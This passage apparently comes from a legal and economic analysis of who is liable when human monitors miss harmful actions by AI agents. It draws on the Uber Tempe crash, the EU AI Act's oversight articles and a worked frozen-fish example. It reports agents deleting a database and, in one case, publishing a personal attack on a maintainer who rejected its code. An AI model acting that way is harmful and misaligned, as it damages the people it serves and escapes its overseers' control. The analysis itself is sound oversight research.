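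If the driver's speed follows a bell curve around 65 mph with a standard deviation of 3 mph, it will be above 70 about 5% of the time. If checking the speedometer more often reduced the standard deviation to 2 mph, the share would fall to 0.6%. Aiming for 63 mph instead, with the original standard deviation, would reduce it to about 1%. No reasonable amount of effort would bring it to zero. For a monitor, the equivalents of these precautions are taking breaks, silencing a phone and asking for help when the queue grows too long.

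The proposed change in the law is easiest to see in symbols. Let x₁ be the care someone takes at the moment of the accident and x₂ the person's second-order precaution, and let x₁\* and x₂\* be the levels that the law considers reasonable. Under the usual rule, someone whose lapse causes harm is liable when

x₁ < x₁\*.

With a lapse defence, that person is liable only when

x₁ < x₁\* and x₂ < x₂\*.

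The injured person would still have to prove the lapse. The defendant would then have to prove that x₂ was high enough, because the defendant has better access to the evidence.

### Whether courts should excuse reasonable lapses

The fairness argument for the defence is that someone who lapses no more often than other reasonable people is no worse than they are, only unluckier. But Cooter and Porat argue mainly that the defence would give people better reasons to prepare properly and to keep records of their preparation. They favour it for doctors but not for drivers, partly because doctors' work benefits other people while driving endangers them. A monitor is more like a doctor in this respect, while the firm is more like a driver because its agents create the danger.

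An obvious objection is that the injured person loses the same amount whether or not the lapse was reasonable. Strict liability for lapses is a kind of insurance for victims, as Grady notes, although lawyers and trials make it expensive. Believers in corrective justice would add that the victim did nothing wrong either, and that the monitor's bad luck is a poor reason to make the victim bear the loss. The objection is much weaker if the defence protects only the monitor and the employer still has to pay.

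Courts also have trouble telling how hard someone tried. For example, it is hard to check whether a driver was watching the road carefully before hitting a pedestrian. A court would have much more evidence about a monitor's effort than it has about a driver's after most car accidents, because software can record how long each review took, which files the monitor opened and when the monitor took a break. Seeded tests also measure how often the monitor catches planted problems. These records still don't show whether someone who kept a file open for three minutes read it.

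Another worry is that the defence would make people less careful. They might rely on a good track record to excuse carelessness, or describe deliberate carelessness as a lapse. Cooter and Porat give the example of a driver who hits a parked car and says their foot slipped, while the claimant says the driver was reaching for a cassette on the floor. They reply that courts routinely resolve such factual disputes, and that the defence would not cover deliberate fault. In monitoring, records would often settle the dispute, so the case for a lapse defence is stronger than in driving. No court is known to have adopted one for people who oversee AI agents.

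### Emergencies, judgment and execution

Courts already make allowances that resemble a lapse defence. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a person who faces unexpected danger and has no time to weigh the options is not negligent merely because a better response becomes obvious later. The doctrine does not protect people who caused the emergency through their own negligence. It might protect a monitor who has ten seconds to choose between two bad ways of stopping a runaway agent, but it would not protect one working through a long queue, because a heavy workload is neither sudden nor unexpected.

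Courts also tend to be more lenient toward errors of judgment than errors of execution. Cooter and Porat describe a California case, *Powell v. Kleinman*, in which doctors had failed to diagnose a spinal injury promptly. The court held that the doctors could not be liable for initially deciding not to test for weakness, but could be liable for failing to carry out a scan they had decided on and for assuming, without checking, that the hospital had done another test.

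As further evidence, Cooter and Porat classify roughly 80% of 191,082 American malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005 as claims about execution. The evidence is weak, because the categories are rough and the figures include claims in which the doctor was not found at fault. Bad execution may also be easier to prove.

The same distinction applies to approvals. Grigorev considered his agent's reason for running "terraform destroy" before he allowed it, so he made an error of judgment. Someone who approves a command without reading it makes an error of execution. A monitor who writes a short reason for approving a serious action therefore helps the firm learn from mistakes and leaves evidence that they used judgment.

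Belonging to a profession sometimes protects a person from liability for a lapse. In *Myers v. Beem* (1985), a Colorado lawyer forgot to file an injured client's claim before the deadline and admitted to having "screwed up". The jury still found for the lawyer, and the appeal court upheld the verdict, saying that a lawyer owes the knowledge, skill and judgment ordinary in the profession but need not be infallible. But Grady treats this case as an exception. A surgeon who forgets to count the sponges before closing a wound cannot plead an innocent mistake. Reviewing 200 flagged actions a day is more like counting sponges than running a lawsuit, and monitors do not yet have a recognised profession whose ordinary skill a court could use as a standard.

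### When everyone does the same

A monitor or firm might argue that its conduct was normal for the industry. Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. With working radios, the crews would have heard a storm warning in time to take shelter, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held that this custom was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

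By the same reasoning, approving permission prompts by reflex does not become reasonable just because Claude Code users approve nearly all of them. Custom can also count against a defendant. If most firms' monitors check a customer's records before allowing changes to that customer's equipment, a monitor who skips this step will have to explain why.

But the case is a greater threat to firms than to individual monitors. A tug owner could buy a radio once and benefit from it on every voyage, and a firm can buy a better display or hire another monitor. Nobody can buy steady attention in the same way. Some of Anthropic's testers were probably being lazy when they approved dangerous commands, but most people may behave that way when facing a long series of prompts. A court could reasonably expect an industry to install better safeguards without expecting every worker to be far more attentive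 than the average person.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The most detailed account is the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

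The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross its path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over, and not to brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

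Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for nearly a third of the trip, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

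Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance.

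The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame or determine legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages from an accident.

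Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019), which had taken the case because the office in neighbouring Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, told Maricopa prosecutors that it had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

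### Whether the driver was a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame when a system they had limited control over goes wrong. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes this as protecting the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

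Much of the Uber case fits this description. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although Uber had disabled one safeguard, removed another and seldom used a third. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Psychologists have known for decades that people do this kind of monitoring badly when the machine rarely fails. Her lawyer said that once Uber left her alone in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

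But her control was not very limited at the decisive moment. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Htin calls her a "liability sponge" and sees the streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement, because a brain with too little to do looks for stimulation. This is hard to accept because the programme was playing for the entire trip, so fatigue from that evening's watch cannot explain why she started it. Overconfidence after 73 uneventful drives is a more plausible explanation, but starting a programme before a drive is still a decision rather than a lapse.

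Elish's argument would be much stronger if Vasquez had been looking at the road while her mind wandered, or entering notes on the tablet as Uber required. A civil court might still have found her negligent for letting her mind wander, but a manslaughter conviction would have been less likely. An Arkansas judge quoted by Cooter and Porat said that almost every driver has at some time run a stop sign through a momentary lapse, and thought such a lapse was enough for a damages claim but not for manslaughter.

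The case therefore supports part of the argument. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Uber's decisions mattered just as much as they would have otherwise. The company also faced some consequences, as investigators criticised it at length, Arizona suspended its testing and it settled with the family. When one employee is obviously at fault, firms that use AI agents risk stopping their search for other causes too early. If Uber had dismissed Vasquez and changed nothing else, the next driver would have had the same dull task, alone in a car with its automatic emergency braking still disabled.

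### The 190th review of the day

Suppose the invented firm uses its middle threshold, so its two monitors each receive 200 flags a day. Late one afternoon, one monitor's 190th review of the day is an agent's request to set a customer's cold store to 4°C to save energy. The monitor approves it, and $5,000 of frozen fish spoils. The customer has lost property, so it can sue for negligence. A real court might weigh these invented facts differently.

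Whether the monitor is at fault depends first on what the prompt showed. It gave the new temperature and the agent's reason, but not the old temperature or the contents of the store. The new temperature, 4°C, is normal for a refrigerator but would thaw the food in a freezer, so the monitor could not tell from the prompt alone whether the change was safe. But the prompt linked to the store's record, which listed frozen fish at −20°C, so anyone who read the record would have seen the problem.

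According to the log, the monitor approved the request after six seconds without opening the link. This was an error of execution rather than judgment, because the monitor never looked at the evidence. Reading the record would have taken about 20 seconds, or 33 cents of the monitor's time. At this threshold, 2% of flagged actions are harmful, so the expected loss was $100. By the Hand formula, the check was clearly worth making.

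The workload makes the mistake easier to understand. The firm itself estimates that a monitor has time for 120 careful reviews a day, and this monitor was already 70 reviews past that number. With 200 flags to review, the monitor had an average of 1.8 minutes for each, which was enough for a 20-second check, but few people could do that check 200 times a day without ever missing one. As the pharmacist's case suggests, a court might give the workload little weight when judging the monitor, though it would count heavily against the firm.

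The monitors' lack of training with cold stores matters less here. The firm had taught them how to approve and refuse actions but had given them no practice with cold stores. Because the standard of care is objective, inexperience would be a poor excuse, and nobody needs special training to know that frozen fish must stay frozen. If the record had contained only an engineering code, the lack of training would matter much more.

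The monitor also knew less about the risk than the firm did. Two weeks earlier, another agent had made the same mistake, and a customer had noticed it in time. Managers knew about this but did not warn the monitors. The monitor knew only that flagged actions were riskier than others. That made it reasonable to check this request, but did not show that it was especially dangerous.

Finally, any monitor could hold an action without permission, and a delay of a few minutes would have done no harm. If managers had punished people for slowing the queue, monitors would have had little power to do this in practice, and the monitor in this case would have been much closer to Elish's description.

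On these facts, a court applying the ordinary rule would probably find the monitor negligent. An employer is commonly liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the firm would owe the customer $5,000. The customer would not have to prove that the firm had overloaded anyone.

A lapse defence might excuse the monitor if the records showed steady work, regular breaks and perhaps an earlier complaint about the number of flags. If it also freed the firm from liability for the monitor's mistake, the customer would have to prove that the firm's own carelessness had caused the loss, which could be difficult. Under the assumptions used earlier, two monitors miss 45% of the harmful actions they review and four would miss 30%. Better staffing would have prevented only a third of the misses, so the probability that understaffing caused the loss is one third, and courts usually require more than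 one half. Cooter and Porat suggest that courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability, which here would give the customer about $1,667. A defence that excused the monitor but left the employer liable would spare an overworked employee without making the customer bear the loss.

Now suppose the record had wrongly listed chilled drinks at 6°C. The request would have looked harmless even if the monitor had opened the record, so the failure to open it would not have caused the loss. The customer would need to show that someone else had been careless, such as whoever kept the record.

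Suppose instead that the record was correct, but the monitor had been watching television since lunch. The monitor would still be negligent under the ordinary rule. A lapse defence would now fail, because watching television was a choice. The firm would normally still have to pay, and if its managers had known that the monitor did this and ignored it, they would share the blame.

| Facts | Is the monitor negligent under the ordinary rule? | Would a lapse defence excuse the monitor? | When would the firm have to pay? |
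|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Probably | Probably | For its employee's negligence |
| The record wrongly lists chilled drinks | Probably not | Not needed | If someone at the firm was careless, for example in keeping the record |
| The monitor is watching a programme | Yes | No | For its employee's negligence |

Whether to discipline the monitor is a separate decision. Before punishing the monitor in the original version, the firm could compare how many seeded tests each monitor misses late in the day. If the other monitor misses just as many after 190 reviews, replacing this one is unlikely to prevent another customer from losing their fish.

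## What deployers and developers owe

The monitor who approved the thawing of the fish did not control how many flags arrived each day or what the prompt showed. The deployer set the workload, and the developer designed the agent. In the European Union, the AI Act gives both organisations explicit duties to make human oversight work, although the main ones do not apply yet. The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind, so negligence law matters more there.

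### What the AI Act asks of developers

The Act's oversight rules cover AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
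- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The developer needs to provide for each of these only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It can build a safeguard into the system or tell the deployer what to do. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

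The provision on automation bias concerns awareness of the bias, not its prevention, so a developer might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Such a paragraph would probably achieve little, since Mackworth's participants did no better after he warned them when to expect more skips. The stop button is also limited, because it would not have helped anyone facing a nine-second deletion unless the agent also paused before deleting. But the developer must also make oversight effective as a whole, and a manual and a button may not be enough.

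### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving monitors formal authority would probably not be enough if managers then punished them for slowing the queue.

Neither article mentions fatigue or limits how many decisions one person may review, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, however, so those could matter a great deal. If the instructions capped each monitor at 120 reviews a day and the firm assigned 200, a regulator could easily show a breach. If the instructions set no cap, the regulator would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work, which is a natural reading but one a firm could dispute.

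Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. The invented firm's managers told nobody about the earlier freezer mistake, which might itself have been a breach if the system had been high-risk.

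Regulators will find it harder to decide whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined what counts as effective oversight, or how well overseers must recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits. Seeded tests would provide one measure, the catch rate, but the Act sets no minimum for it.

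### Which agents the rules cover, and when

Many AI agents fall outside these rules. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the justice system and democratic processes. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, can also be high-risk.

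In May 2026, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft makes a system's intended purpose decisive. Having a person approve the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk even if a manager approved every ranking, while a general coding agent would normally not be, even if it made a mistake as expensive as deleting a company's database.

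*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Applies now, in a weaker form |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Starts 2 December 2027 |
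| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Starts 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers change agents often, so some agents may lose the exemption quickly.

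The duty in Article 4 matters most to ordinary deployers today because it covers all AI systems. Firms originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, taking into account people's training and the setting in which they use the system. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A deployer that taught its monitors only which buttons to press would struggle to show that it had considered the setting. It would have a much better case if it had taught them how its agents fail, even if a monitor later missed an alert.

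### What the revised Product Liability Directive adds

Regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act's duties. A person harmed by a product may be able to claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union expressly includes software. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

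Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and twelve others had drafts.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to prevent it. This could matter for an automatic check sold as a safeguard. A single miss would not prove the check defective, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection, but it would count against the developer.

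Suppose the agent had thawed a family's freezer instead of a fish merchant's, and the invented firm's monitor had approved the change. The family could claim compensation from the agent's developer if they proved that a defect in the agent caused the damage. The developer could not reduce the compensation by blaming the monitor, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the family had carelessly approved the change themselves, a court could reduce their compensation or refuse it.

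The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the family had made a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect unless the developer proved otherwise. The same presumption applies when a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. After Article 14 takes effect, a court might therefore presume that a high-risk agent is defective if nobody can stop it.

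The fish merchant, however, would get nothing under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used professionally. For this reason, the Directive would not cover most of the invented firm's $5,000 losses. It also sets no standard for monitors and leaves deployers' liability mostly to national law. But a deployer can count as the manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's.

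### American statutes and court rulings

Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by showing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Yao describes an incident from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post. Under AB 316, an operator could not defend a lawsuit simply by saying that the agent wrote the post on its own, but the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

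Other state measures concern how organisations manage risk. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Htin describes a California proposal, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI takes actions in critical infrastructure. He also describes a Texas law that protects developers from liability if they follow a recognised risk management framework.

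The court ruling closest to a case about a missed alert is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The federal court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the cases and then defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The ruling is weak guidance for someone who reviews 200 flagged actions a day, because the lawyers had only a handful of citations to check and owed professional duties to the court. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as a sign that courts may treat AI systems as products, but that ruling concerned the maker of a chatbot, not the care that a monitor must take.

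None of these statutes, proposals or rulings sets a catch rate, a maximum workload or any other standard of alertness for people who monitor agents. Judges would have to work one out from ordinary negligence law. Yao suggests that they use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what people had authorised. This works well when an agent never asked for approval, but after a missed alert the log records an approval, which could make the monitor look entirely responsible. The log would be a fairer guide if it also recorded what the prompt showed and how many other flags were waiting.

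### Htin's duty to design workable oversight

Htin would judge negligence mainly by how the organisation prepared. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. The design would include displays that show when the AI is uncertain, training in how the system fails, and "friction", meaning steps that slow people down and make them think, such as having a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score.

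Htin's case for failure training draws on the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice the engine readings for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive. He argues that people who have never practised recognising a particular failure will often respond too late. American railway regulators already require training on the limits of automated train control.

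If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised technical standard. Developers and deployers would also have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that other firms would know about the risks.

Htin's proposal fits the frozen fish case well. The prompt left out the old temperature, the monitors had never practised with cold stores, and managers did not disclose a near miss. A court could find the firm careless on these facts without deciding how alert a reasonable person would have been on the 190th review. But the presumption against the developer would not help the customer, because anyone can explain why the fish thawed.

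A firm can follow a good process and still get bad results. Friction takes up monitors' time. Spending 30 seconds writing a reason for each of 200 decisions would use 100 of a monitor's 360 usable minutes in a day, leaving 1.3 minutes per flag instead of 1.8. Requiring reasons only for the ten most serious actions would take five minutes. Extra information on the display can also backfire, as when Magentic-UI's new display made people more confident in wrong answers.

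Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. At the middle threshold, the invented firm could meet a standard for paperwork and interface design while its monitors missed 45% of the harmful actions they reviewed. It would be a better test if courts also asked whether the firm had measured the share of harmful actions its monitors caught and acted on the result.

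### Whether a duty of vigilance makes breach certain

Htin also argues that if a law such as the AI Act requires people to do something they cannot do reliably, it in effect requires them to break it. The deployer then breaks the law simply by operating the system, and the monitor takes the blame for a failure that was bound to happen.

The arithmetic supports him if the duty is never to miss a harmful action. Suppose a monitor sees four harmful actions on each of 250 working days and has a 99% chance of stopping each one, which is far better than any reviewer of agents described so far. The chance of getting through the year without a miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

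A law can require oversight without requiring monitors to catch every problem. A deployer can hire enough monitors, train them, give them breaks and run seeded tests, and a developer can make its agent pause and show what a command will do. They can do these things reliably because they decide on each measure only once or occasionally. Articles 14 and 26 mostly require measures of this kind. Under such a law, a missed problem would be evidence that the arrangements might be inadequate, but would not in itself be a breach.

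This reply is less convincing when no arrangement would let a person judge the output, as with Htin's example of the doctor and the scan. If effective oversight meant checking each result, a developer could comply only by withholding a tool that might save lives. The hospital could instead test the tool on scans with known outcomes and let doctors stop using it when its accuracy fell. The hospital would then oversee the system instead of each decision, and Article 14 leaves room for this by requiring safeguards that suit the context.

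Even a well-run firm will sometimes miss a harmful action. Limiting the firm's duty to staffing and design leaves open who should bear the resulting loss, although under ordinary negligence law the employer often pays anyway.

### Abungu on foreseeing the type of harm

Negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and some American states consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed any duty at all. A developer might therefore argue that it owes nothing because nobody could have predicted the strange way its agent failed. Abungu wants those courts to ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. If an agent postponed a heart patient's operation for reasons its developer never imagined, for example, it would be enough that an agent which schedules operations could foreseeably injure a patient by malfunctioning.

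The strongest part of Abungu's argument is that developers create the uncertainty by choosing designs that perform better but are harder to understand and predict. If unpredictability then protected them from lawsuits, they would benefit from a risk they had imposed on other people. Abungu would still let courts examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote, so developers would not be liable for every freak accident.

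Suppose the cold store had held medicine instead of fish, and a patient became ill after taking a spoiled dose. Under Abungu's rule, the developer could still be liable even if it never foresaw an agent thawing medicine to save energy, because an agent that controls medical storage could foreseeably injure patients. The same reasoning could apply to the missed alert. Developers know that users approve nearly all prompts, so they can foresee that a monitor will sometimes approve a dangerous one, even if they cannot predict which.

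Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury and only developers of agents that run with little or no human oversight, so it would not help the owner of the fish. Yao raises the more general problem that foreseeing a type of harm can show that someone owed a duty but not how to divide the fault among several parties. If the developer, the deployer and the monitor could all foresee a missed alert, a court still has to compare what each could have done about it.

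### Diamantis on what to compare an algorithm with

To decide whether an AI system was unreasonably dangerous, a court needs something to compare it with. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that human performance alone would often be too low a standard, while there may be too few similar systems for a comparison with other AI. He proposes combining them. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for everyone engaged in the same activity, both people and AI:

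combined rate = total injuries caused by people and AI ÷ total actions by people and AI.

Suppose people make 900,000 changes to cold-store temperatures a year and spoil the contents 90 times, while agents make 100,000 changes and spoil the contents 5 times. The combined rate is 9.5 per 100,000 changes, so an agent that spoiled 7 loads per 100,000 would pass. If agents instead made 900,000 of the million changes and both groups kept the same error rates, the combined rate would drop to 5.5 per 100,000, and the same agent would fail. The standard therefore becomes stricter as safer systems spread, which gives firms a reason to keep improving and to release only systems that make people safer overall.

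Applying this standard to a missed alert requires deciding whether to count every harmful action the agents attempt or only those that get past the monitors. At the middle threshold, the invented firm's agents attempt 10 harmful actions in every 20,000, or 5 per 10,000. Its monitors stop 4.4 of the 10, so 5.6 get through, or 2.8 per 10,000. If the combined rate for similar work were 4 per 10,000, the agents would be negligent on their own but reasonable with their monitors. Counting only the harm that gets through makes sense for judging the deployer, which runs both the agents and the monitoring. Courts should look at the agent alone when judging the developer, because otherwise a developer could rely on its customers' monitors to make a dangerous agent look safe.

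A good average can also hide a careless mistake. An agent with a better record than any person might still repeat the freezer error that managers already knew about. If courts looked only at injury rates, the firm could escape liability for failing to pass on a warning, even though doing so would have taken almost no effort. The rate is useful evidence of whether an agent was safe enough to deploy, but courts would still need the Hand formula to judge particular precautions.

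### Herbosch on adapting existing law

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law can handle most harm by agents if courts refine it. He disagrees with the many scholars who assume that opaque and unpredictable software breaks the usual rules on causation, because courts already deal with similar uncertainty in medical cases, where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He finds that special problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the firms that bear the risk. He concludes that a completely new regime for all AI is unnecessary and would discard rules that judges have tested over many years.

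He also distinguishes people who choose to use an agent from those who have no say. The fish merchant hired a firm that uses agents and could have asked for a contract that covered spoiled stock. A patient may not know that an agent schedules the hospital's operations. The patient has a stronger claim to legal protection because they had no chance to bargain for it.

His comparison with medicine helps with the hardest part of the missed-alert case, proving that understaffing caused the loss. A patient whose doctor reduced an already small chance of recovery faces the same problem. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance, which is close to the proportional damages that Cooter and Porat suggest.

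Without such a refinement, existing law would remain strict about the monitor's six-second mistake but lenient about the decision to give that monitor 200 flags. Herbosch's case for keeping ordinary tort law is therefore persuasive only if courts make the refinements, at least on causation.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with unreliable vigilance by not depending on it while a car drives itself. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene immediately. A test car would not qualify while it needed a safety driver, as Uber's did in Arizona, and the driver would keep the usual responsibilities.

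When an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. That person still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. The company behind the feature, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer normally has to compensate the victims under a 2018 Act and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

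The user-in-charge has to respond when the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time. The car must keep driving safely during that time and cope safely if nobody responds. When the time runs out, the person is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. In 2025, the government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

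An agent that pauses and asks for approval is like a car that issues a transition demand, provided it gives the monitor enough time and does nothing dangerous if nobody answers. If the agent carries on while a monitor watches, it is more like Uber's test car. Lawmakers could adopt the same division for agents by holding monitors responsible only for clear requests they had time to consider, and holding the deployer or developer responsible for everything else.

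But the British scheme also depends on a regulator that approves each type of car before anyone can use it without watching the road, and on compulsory insurance that compensates victims. Most AI agents have neither. If lawmakers relieved monitors of responsibility without requiring an organisation to pay instead, victims would bear the losses.

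## How liability rules change the design of monitoring

A firm has much more reason to prevent its agents' mistakes if it expects to pay for them than if it expects somebody else to. Liability rules therefore affect how many monitors the firm hires, where it sets the alert threshold, what it records and how much work it gives to agents.

### Care and activity

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared people's incentives under negligence with those under strict liability, where they pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were.

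Suppose a firm gives its agents z actions a day, which are worth b(z) to it, and spends x on care for each action. Each action then has a probability p(x) of causing a loss L. Counting customers as well as the firm, the best result is the one that maximises

b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × L).

A strictly liable firm pays all of these costs, so it has reason to choose the best values of both x and z. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care, x\*, owes no damages and maximises only

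b(z) − z × x\*.

The firm still takes the right amount of care, but it ignores the harm that care doesn't prevent, so it gives its agents too much work.

At the invented firm, the cheapest arrangement was the middle threshold with four monitors. It cost $2,000 a day in wages and let through 4.4 harmful actions, which caused $22,000 of loss. Suppose these losses fall on customers who can sue. Suppose also that the firm could save $1,500 a day by giving its agents a tenth more work. Monitoring the extra work equally well would cost $200, and the extra harm would cost customers $2,200, so the firm and its customers would be $900 worse off in total. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm would not have to pay for the harm, so it would gain $1,300 and go ahead. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate the customers and would lose $900, so it would leave the extra work to people.

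To judge whether the extra work was worth doing, courts would need to know the value of each task. They seldom ask such questions, even about whether a careful driver needed to make a trip. They can more easily examine the number of flags per monitor. If they treat this as part of reasonable care, a firm can't add work without adding monitors. But it can still add both, and the harm that occurs despite reasonable care will grow.

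American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The second condition would probably exclude ordinary coding agents because so many firms use them. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) criticises that condition. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some harms caused by AI.

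### Five rules at the invented firm

The table shows what a deployer would do if every injured customer made a claim and the deployer cared only about its own costs. The last row assumes that the defence for second-order precaution protects the deployer as well as the monitor.

| Rule | Staffing | Alert threshold | Automatic checks | Records | Work given to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the monitor is liable | As few people as possible | Loose, if a flag shifts the blame | Cheap ones | Who approved what | Too much |
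| The deployer is liable for negligence | Four monitors, if courts require them | Middle, if courts require it | Those that courts know to require | Evidence of reasonable care | Too much |
| The deployer is strictly liable | Four monitors | Middle | Any that save more than they cost | Whatever helps to prevent losses | About the right amount |
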